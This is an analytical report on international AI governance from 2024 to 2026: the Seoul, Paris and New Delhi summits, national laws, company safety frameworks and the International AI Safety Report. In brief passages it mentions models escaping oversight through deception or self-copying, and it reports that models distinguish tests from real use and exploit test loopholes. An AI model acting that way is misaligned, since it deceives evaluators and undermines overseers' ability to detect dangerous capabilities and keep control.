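Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. State laws in California and New York provide part of one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 15 days. New York's similar law sets a 72-hour limit for these reports.

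The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The code's rules on thresholds are stricter than the Seoul text. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Mistral therefore has to give regulators a framework, though it has not published one.

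Publishing a framework was voluntary in Seoul, but California now requires it of the largest developers and can fine them for not following what they published. Under both the Californian law and the EU code, developers still choose their own thresholds. The risk of a fine also gives them a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

Companies have started to keep separate documents for legal compliance. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, remains separate. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Keeping the documents separate makes it easier for a company to meet its legal duties while revising its more ambitious promises as it likes.

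### What became of shared risk thresholds

In the ministerial statement, governments also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the threshold at which a frontier model's risks would be severe. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. Britain put this more strongly in its release, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds", though the word "shared" does not appear in that part of the statement.

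The ministers did agree on two kinds of capability to worry about. One was the ability to give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This agreement was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates endorsed it alongside the United States.

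No common threshold followed, either in the Paris statement of February 2025 or in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, although France and India had both signed up in Seoul to work on one. The promise was easy to drop because the ministers named no one to draft the proposals, the summit series had no secretariat to do it, and France was free to set a different agenda. A government that did nothing broke no commitment, because the Seoul statement recorded only an ambition.

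The companies had to set their own thresholds for severe harm, and these differ widely. xAI's threshold for deliberate misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's is thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define it. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's.

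A common threshold would also have helped with the problem Anthropic cited when it dropped the pause, since no company would fall behind by stopping at a line that applied to all of them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. As the Future of Life Institute points out, neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide. The ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals by February 2025 on where severe risk begins, but China, whose developers would also have to stop, had not signed their statement.

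## Why did the United States and Britain not sign in Paris?

The American government gave no official reason for not signing the Paris statement, so the available explanations come from unnamed officials and commentators. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Both governments had endorsed the declarations at Bletchley Park and Seoul, which were no more binding than the Paris statement.

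### From "safety" to "action"

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, held at the Grand Palais in February 2025. The French organisers divided the preparations into five areas: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the main subject at Bletchley Park, became part of the work on trust.

The governance group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, and met for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, describe its task as finding points of consensus and mapping the field, from technical standards to safety frameworks.

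The summit's new title reflected a change of purpose. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and draw investors. More than 1,000 people attended, which Caroli thinks made consensus harder but helped France attract money.

The mood had also changed in January, when Donald Trump returned to the White House and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at apparently much lower cost. DeepSeek's model convinced some Europeans that they could still compete.

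### What the statement contains and who signed it

The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada has six numbered paragraphs. It sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on work and labour markets;
- sustainability "for people and the planet";
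- international cooperation on governance.

To deliver these, the signatories point to a new platform for public-interest AI, discussions on AI and energy, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They reaffirm their commitment to the two UN bodies planned in the Global Digital Compact, the Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel. They also "note" the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. The statement contains no deadlines, sums of money or numerical targets.

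The Canadian list has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Many news reports counted all 60 as countries. A longer list, reproduced by Digital Watch, adds organisations such as the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face, but leaves out Cambodia.

China signed in Paris, though it had not signed in Seoul. According to the German broadcaster DW, the co-hosts had secured its support. The text also suited China. Beijing had argued for open-source AI at Bletchley Park, and the Paris text includes support for "open AI models". It lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the next milestones, and it contains no request for countries to let outsiders test their models.

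The EU had committed itself to the text before the summit opened. All the member states' delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Any substantive late change would probably have meant consulting them again, which left little room to revise the text to win over a reluctant government.

### The American refusal

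Vice-President JD Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day, on his first trip abroad in office. The transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) begins with a joke about free wine, after which Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. He made four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be the partner of choice for other countries.
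2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and would not become a tool for censorship.
4. AI would make workers more productive, and it would never replace them.

Much of the speech criticised European law. Vance objected to the Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police their content, and to the cost of complying with the EU's data protection rules. He called it a "terrible mistake" for foreign governments to put more pressure on American technology companies. He also warned against partnerships with "authoritarian regimes" that export subsidised cameras and 5G equipment. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Vance left before the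 next speaker, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen.

His most substantial argument was that the companies asking most loudly for safety regulation are often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the companies. The concern is real, since a large developer can afford compliance costs that would put a start-up out of business. But it is a less persuasive objection to the Paris statement, which proposes no regulation and lists avoiding market concentration among its priorities.

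Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. He called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it, and near the end he said that safety concerns had not all gone "out the window".

The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to set out its reasons for not signing. Other people supplied several:

- An official from a signatory country, who was present for talks on the text, said language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The Financial Times reported this in an article republished as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.
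- On the first day of the summit, The Times reported that Washington had insisted the text should not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, recounts the story.
- Caroli adds reported American objections to references to inclusivity and diversity. A commentary in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* makes a similar connection, suggesting that some people may see the call for "inclusive" AI as the kind of bias Vance attacked.

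These accounts fit the published text well. It discusses energy and the environment and cites General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO, so a government that wanted the environment and the UN left out would have had grounds to object. It does not mention existential risk, so Washington had nothing left to object to on that point. The multilateralism explanation has the best source, a participant in the talks, though that person is anonymous and from a country on the other side of the argument.

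The Paris declaration does not regulate anything, so Vance's dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation for the US refusal to sign. The Trump administration was also not opposed to summit declarations in general, since it endorsed the one in New Delhi a year later.

### The British refusal

Britain gave its reasons on the day and repeated them five months later in a letter from Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, who had promised a written answer to a question in the House of Lords. Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". She pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

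Downing Street had explained the decision slightly differently on 11 February, saying the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security", as reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). A spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington: "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

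The official criticism of the text is accurate. The statement lists existing forums, from the OECD to the G20, and calls for them to avoid duplicating each other's work, but it does not set out which should do what. It says AI should be "secure" but does not mention national security, cyberattacks or weapons. After the ministers' agreement in Seoul on chemical and biological weapons, Britain had reason to think Paris was a step backwards.

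It is harder to see why those gaps justified a refusal. Governments routinely sign vague declarations, and Britain itself had written one at Bletchley Park. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

Anonymous sources gave other explanations. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is in tension with the official complaint that it lacked clarity. A British government source quoted by the trade publication PYMNTS blamed specific language that Britain had been unable to change. Both accounts could be true if ministers objected to a particular phrase, but neither source identified one.

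Many commentators suspected that Britain did not want to side against the United States, though no British official confirmed this motive. *AI summit in Paris*, a report by the German technology site heise online, mentions accounts that London saw a joint declaration as worthwhile only if the leading AI nation supported it. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left open the chance to work closely with American partners.

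The denials were not entirely convincing either. On the Tuesday, Keir Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", although The Times had reported the American demands the day before. British ministers may well have had both motives. They had a genuine complaint about security, and signing a weak text would have somewhat damaged relations with Washington.

Critics thought Britain would lose influence by not signing. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the decision risked undercutting the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. Passing its own legislation would have been the obvious way for Britain to show that it wanted something stronger than the Paris text. Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition" to bring forward an AI bill, but in late 2026 companies were still submitting models for British testing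 voluntarily.

### What else came out of Paris

The summit produced several initiatives that did not depend on American or British support for the statement.

The foundation **Current AI** grew out of the statement's "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". It launched with $400 million to support shared datasets and open-source tools. Its nine founding governments were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Switzerland, philanthropic funds and companies such as Salesforce also backed it.

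The Paris statement's environmental language alone is unlikely to have kept Britain from signing, because Britain did join the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI. The coalition began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, and France leads it with ITU and the UN Environment Programme. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) describes it as a forum for dialogue and joint projects.

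**The investment announcements** were much larger. Macron said investors had pledged about €109 billion for AI in France over the next few years. The United Arab Emirates was expected to provide €30 billion to €50 billion of it for a data centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion. Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion European plan. It combined €50 billion from the EU with €150 billion that a group of more than 60 companies and investors had already pledged. The plan includes €20 billion for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models.

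**ROOST**, a smaller project backed by OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, develops free tools for detecting child sexual abuse material.

All these sums were pledged during the week of the summit, and the largest were to be spent over several years, so they do not measure what the projects had delivered by 2026. The statement did not require anyone to report progress to the New Delhi summit. The Paris promises with the clearest results concern the two UN bodies, which now exist, but the UN had planned both before Paris.

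The summit series also continued, and India's summit went ahead as planned. After the Paris summit, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits because Paris had produced so little, and that they wanted to concentrate on existing bodies.

### Did Paris abandon safety?

Many of the people who had welcomed Bletchley Park were disappointed by the Paris summit. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". These critics argued that frontier models had become far more capable since 2023 while governments had become less interested in the dangers. Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report came out less than two weeks before the summit, but he spent much of the week discussing its findings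 at side events. Companies that had published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul used the main stage to show new products instead of the frameworks.

Other critics were more concerned about inequality. A participant wrote in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* that the meeting had missed its chance to address the global inequalities that AI is making worse. Christy Hoffman, head of the international union federation UNI, warned in Paris that productivity gains could turn AI into "yet another engine of inequality".

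France argued that governing AI includes deciding who can use the technology, what happens to the workers it affects and where the electricity comes from, as well as preventing catastrophes. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, told the summit that AI's environmental path was "unsustainable". After Vance attacked regulation, Macron defended it, saying "We need these rules for AI to move forward". He closed the conference by calling for international governance and a framework of trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*. The day before, though, he had urged the EU to simplify its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world".

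There is a good argument for the broader agenda. A country without computing power or trained engineers has little use for an agreement on testing frontier models, and the civil society groups that criticised Bletchley Park had asked for more attention to work and inequality. The agenda had already begun to broaden in Seoul, where leaders put "innovative and inclusive" beside "safe" in the title of their declaration.

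The Paris statement uses "safe" or "safety" six times and praises the earlier summits for their work on safety, so Caroli's claim that safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents is too strong. But the statement's only specific commitments on safety are to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. It does not mention frontier AI, loss of control, biological weapons or shared risk thresholds. The critics were therefore right that the Paris summit dropped the work on severe risks.

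The text does little for France's own topics either. Access fared best, because Current AI had funding. On jobs, the signatories recognised a need for more knowledge and proposed observatories to gather it. On energy, they noted that they had held the first discussion of the subject at any of the summits, and they welcomed another observatory. France made a reasonable case that jobs and energy belong in AI governance, but the statement it drafted commits governments only to studying them and sets no rules or targets.

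## What did New Delhi agree, and why could both Washington and Beijing endorse it?

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 imposes no obligations on governments and leaves out most of what had divided them in Paris a year earlier. It does not contain the words "safety", "governance" or "human rights", or mention the United Nations. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and the EU all endorsed it. India, the first host from the Global South, wanted the summit to address who gets to use AI, and most of the declaration lists voluntary projects for spreading the technology.

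### A trade fair and a leaders' day

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, puts attendance at about 600,000 and counts 22 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 100 countries. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by participants from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts attendance at 300,000, which is still two thousand times the attendance at Bletchley Park.

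An exhibition took up most of the space and most of the week, with more than 300 exhibitors in ten themed pavilions. The day for governments was Thursday 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened a plenary session for leaders and ministers. That evening company executives joined government leaders for a roundtable on investment and research.

Seven working groups, one for each of India's Chakras, did the preparatory work, and their members included foreign experts. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University was China's expert in the group on resilience and energy. He joined several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents, according to I-AIIG (2026), the Tsinghua institute where he is vice dean. China therefore had some influence on the texts before its vice-minister endorsed them.

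### The seven pillars

Each working group produced at least one document or platform, and the declaration covers them in turn. The table follows the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Pillar | What governments recognise | Project or document | How the text qualifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | All countries need affordable access to AI, and the connectivity to use it | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "voluntary and non-binding"; "while respecting national laws" |
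| Economic growth and social good | Open-source and other accessible AI can help good uses to spread | Global AI Impact Commons | "voluntary" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security is important, as are "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | "voluntary and non-binding"; the note is also "voluntary" |
| Science | Scientists in many countries lack the infrastructure to use AI in research | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | "voluntary and collaborative" |
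| Access for social empowerment | AI can give people better access to information and services | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "voluntary and collaborative" |
| Human capital | Workers and officials need training, and the public needs to understand AI | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on the workforce | The principles are "voluntary" |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI needs growing amounts of energy and natural resources | Principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure | The principles are "voluntary" |

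The preamble adds that governments will work together "while respecting national sovereignty", and the conclusion refers again to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Governments only "take note of" most of the projects, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without approving it. A government could endorse the declaration without joining any of its projects.

One example of these projects is the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of AI systems that have already helped patients, farmers or students. Each entry lists the system's results and the money, staff and technology it requires. One entry covers Adalat AI, which Indian courts use. It is easy to copy because its requirements are modest and India shares a common law tradition with several African countries, and a pilot is under way in Africa. Singh and a colleague, Shruti Mittal, warn that the collection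 needs a permanent home, steady funding and constant updating to stay useful, and suggest that it include failures. Their employer helped create it, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

### Who endorsed it

Reports differ on the number of endorsements because more came in after the summit. The first count, on 21 February, was 88. Three days later, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. Colombia brought the total to 92. Singh and colleagues sometimes give the total as 92 countries plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, but the 92 already includes those two.

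The endorsers include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and all 27 EU member states. South Africa, Nigeria and Thailand, which had endorsed the Paris statement, are missing, as is the African Union Commission. Their absence is odd because the declaration was meant to represent the Global South.

### Why rivals could sign the same text

The New Delhi text is easiest to understand next to the Paris one.

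| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Safe" or "safety" six times; praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | Neither word; AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| United Nations | Renewed commitment to the Global Dialogue and the UN Scientific Panel | No mention, only "existing international and other initiatives" |
| International governance | Better coordination as a priority | No mention |
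| Rights | Human rights, gender equality, humanitarian law | No mention |
| Environment | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient AI systems |
| Market power | "Avoiding market concentration" | No mention |

The word "safe" seems to have been removed deliberately. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and according to Singh and colleagues it proposed an "AI Safety Commons". In the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, the corresponding pillar was already called "Secure and Trusted AI" and the project was called the "Trusted AI Commons".

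The United States had reportedly objected in Paris to language on the UN, the environment, existential risk and inclusivity. Of these, only mild language on the environment remained in New Delhi, and it fitted American concerns. The trade publication MeriTalk pointed out that the US Energy Department had itself warned that the country's power grids could not support AI's growing demands without action. MeriTalk also found that the emphasis on security and voluntary industry measures matched the Trump administration's position.

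Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office and led the American delegation, came close to the declaration's wording in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He accepted that policies protecting the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust in AI. He also told governments not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", although that phrase fairly describes the declaration the United States went on to endorse. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation as long as it creates no binding rules and no new international body.

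Washington's relations with India probably mattered as well. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors (Roy, 2026, *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*). The two governments also signed an AI Opportunity Partnership, promising to move "beyond the paralysis of fear", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, writes that the two deals helped to renew the countries' technology relationship after a turbulent 2025. Washington had little to gain by refusing to endorse India's declaration that same week.

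**China** got a text about development. In his speech, Chen Jiachang, its vice-minister for science and technology, promoted a UN resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions they need for AI. The declaration supports the same aim. It also protects national sovereignty and favours open-source AI "where appropriate". China had called for open-source AI at Bletchley Park. However, China had to accept that the text does not mention the UN.

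The declaration also avoids the main dispute between the two powers. It calls for better access to AI resources for "all countries" but does not mention American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The phrase "while respecting national laws" leaves those restrictions untouched. Chinese attendance was low because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year. One participant called it "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

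Russia had not endorsed any of the earlier summit declarations. A reference to humanitarian law, like the one in the Paris statement, would have been awkward for a government at war with another signatory, and the New Delhi declaration did not include one.

The EU gave up the most, since the declaration dropped human rights and international governance, which were both in the Paris statement. But it does not threaten European law. "Appropriate policy frameworks" can cover both the EU's binding AI Act and the voluntary measures that Washington prefers, and governments can invoke national sovereignty whether or not they want to regulate.

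Britain's signature is the hardest to square with its earlier position. It refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the text offered too little clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The New Delhi text does not mention global governance, and on security it notes only that understanding the "potential security aspects remains important". Britain could have made the same complaints in New Delhi, so they may not have been its real reasons for refusing in Paris.

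Singh and colleagues regard the number of endorsements as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. India did set the agenda, and getting both Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text was a diplomatic success. The endorsements are weaker evidence of agreement about AI, because India secured them by removing the disputed subjects.

### What the American delegation offered

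Kratsios spent much of his speech on what the United States wanted to sell. He rejected global governance of AI outright and accused the UN's Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its first session, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

His alternative was "real AI sovereignty". He argued that no country can realistically build every layer of AI for itself, from chips and data centres to models. He said of American firms, "They build it; it's yours," and proposed that a country buy the best technology available, keep its sensitive data at home and let its own companies build on top.

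He came with several programmes to back this up, which are set out in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026):

- Under the **National Champions Initiative**, the Commerce Department will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the packages of American technology it exports there.
- A new **World Bank fund**, launched by the US Treasury, will help countries to pay for AI, alongside new programmes at American export and development lenders.
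- The **Tech Prosperity Corps**, a branch of the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help put AI into public services.
- The **AI Agent Standards Initiative** will develop common technical standards for AI agents.

The programmes were more practical than anything in the declaration. Kratsios said developing countries face two extra obstacles, a lack of money and a lack of technical skills, and the programmes address both. Brookings agrees with him that most countries cannot become completely self-sufficient, but it recommends that they buy from several suppliers.

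A country that takes the offer may not be sovereign, because it owns its data centre but has to keep buying chips and models from American companies, under American export rules. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Nolan (2026) reports his speech in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, along with similar worries from Yoshua Bengio, who thought countries without a trustworthy partner should be preparing a "Plan B".

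Mensch sells an alternative to American models, so he has an interest in the argument. But seven months later the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from Britain's testers, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies.

### The charter and the companies' commitments

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is the document closest to India's main aim. Its supporters want wider access to the basic resources of AI, such as computing power, data and open models, and more innovation suited to local needs. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, compared with 92 for the declaration. The charter is voluntary, so countries with spare chips do not have to share them with countries that have none.

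Thirteen companies signed the **New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments**, which are separate from the similarly named Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which had signed in Seoul, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, according to the consultancy The Asia Group.

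The companies undertook two things:

1. They will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form. The purpose is to give governments evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, as IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* explains.
2. They will improve the testing of their systems in under-represented languages and cultures, working with governments and others on test data and expertise.

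Both would be useful. A labour ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka knows little about how local workers use chatbots, while the companies have detailed records. And a model that works well in English may give poor answers in a language with little training data.

Neither commitment deals with severe risks, and both are hard to enforce. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes wording that allows companies "flexibility" in choosing tools and methods for the language tests. If each company chooses its own method, outsiders cannot easily compare the results. After the summit, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with the industry, called for standardised monitoring so that governments and researchers could check how AI performs in use. The signatories do not appear to have issued a joint progress report by late 2026.

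Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments. He hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less satisfied, saying that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome.

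### The criticism, and India's answer

Daily Sabah pointed out the lack of concrete commitments, and other critics disliked the event itself. Brookings called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Participants told NBC News, in *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), that the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but attracted fewer senior policymakers.

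An article on TechPolicy.Press also argued that the leaders' plenary and the executives' roundtable put multinational companies on a level with governments, while trade unions, human rights defenders and other civil society groups had no comparable platform. Civil society groups did organise their own events during the week, including sessions on testing and safety. But side events do not give unions the access to heads of government that chief executives had on the Thursday evening. The organisers had good reason to provide that access, because the summit was about AI's effects on ordinary people.

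The summit was poorly organised at times. Security staff locked down the venue for a visit by Modi and left delegates stranded without food or water. The public could not enter on 19 February, though some people had registered for that day. An Indian university presented a robot dog as its own work. Social media users recognised it as a model sold by the Chinese company Unitree, and officials told the university to vacate its stand.

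India defended the crowds as deliberate. Brookings reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at its IT ministry, said the government had opened the summit to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, summed up India's cause as "AI for All". Singh and colleagues set out the serious argument behind the slogan at length. The earlier summits focused on how to control the most advanced models, but most countries do not build such models. They need to know whether AI will work in their languages, who controls the computing power and how a successful pilot project can reach a whole population.

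India was right that the first summits had neglected access to AI, but the New Delhi declaration is weak on it too. The signatories agreed that everyone should have access, but they asked nothing of the countries and companies that could provide it. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The signatories did not mention this concentration, and they dropped the Paris language against concentrated markets.

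India itself did better. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges, both from Indian conglomerates, cover much longer periods. Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres powered by renewable energy. The government also set a target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, for its national computing programme by the end of 2026.

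India's new data centres will test its commitment to the seventh pillar. Singh and colleagues cite a projection that capacity will grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, much of it in cities already short of water. India endorsed the summit's voluntary principles on efficient AI, but its own rules let companies build data centres without a full environmental impact assessment.

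## Which institutions did the summits create?

The summits created two institutions that work between meetings: the International AI Safety Report and a network of state bodies that test AI models. Both continued after the agenda changed in Paris and New Delhi, and they now depend more on the British government than on the summits. However, the United States no longer backs the report, and the network has dropped "safety" from its name.

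### How the report is written

The governments at Bletchley Park supported what the UK government first called a "State of the Science" report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, to lead it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the report.

Bengio has the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording. Governments advise him through a panel. Each country invited to Bletchley Park can nominate one member, as can the UN, the EU and the OECD. Some nominees are academics and others are officials. China's is Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park, while Britain's is a government chief scientific adviser. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, but it can't block anything. If its members disagree, Bengio decides, and any member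 who still objects can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, but they cannot weaken findings they dislike in Bengio's report. However, no government has agreed to those findings, as the disclaimer in both full editions makes clear.

The writers must also record disagreements among scientists and the reasons for them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

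The report's rules forbid policy recommendations. The UN Scientific Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, made the same choice in 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise their role as suppliers of evidence. Neutrality has helped to keep China and the EU on the same advisory panel, although they regulate AI very differently. It also lets ministers praise the report without having to accept or reject any particular measure.

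### From the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition

| Date | Edition | Summit | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul | First survey of the evidence |
| January 2025 | First full report | Paris | Capabilities, a wide range of risks, and ways to reduce them |
| October 2025 | First key update | None | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second key update | None | Technical safeguards and risk management |
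| February 2026 | Second full report | New Delhi | Risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities |

The first full report, by 96 experts, had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and market concentration as well as on weapons and loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", partly to avoid duplicating the UN Scientific Panel. It kept jobs and added a chapter on human autonomy, but dropped bias, copyright, privacy and the environment as separate subjects. For the critics of Bletchley Park who had wanted more attention to present harms, the new scope was a step backwards, unless the UN panel covers the dropped subjects. The second edition also has more specific scenarios for the years to 2030, using research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

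The *International AI Safety Report 2025* had two updates because the technology was moving so quickly. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio had to add a note at the front. He admitted that o3 had achieved a breakthrough he had thought was out of reach on a test of abstract reasoning.

Some of the contents become outdated even with updates. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The UN panel estimated in July that the length of such tasks was doubling every four to seven months.

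The International AI Safety Report found that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. This finding has held up better, and it matters directly to the state testing bodies.

### Why the United States withheld its support

The 2025 edition of the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists Saif Khan, an official of the US Commerce Department, among the panel members. In July 2025 the panel list still included an American, a lawyer from the same department. The 2026 edition names 29 countries, all those in the 2025 edition except the United States.

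Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. The officials may have objected to something in the text, or the decision may have been part of a broader withdrawal from international bodies, since the United States left the WHO and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration less than three weeks after the report came out, so it was not rejecting every international text on AI. But that declaration does not mention safety, which is the subject of almost the entire report.

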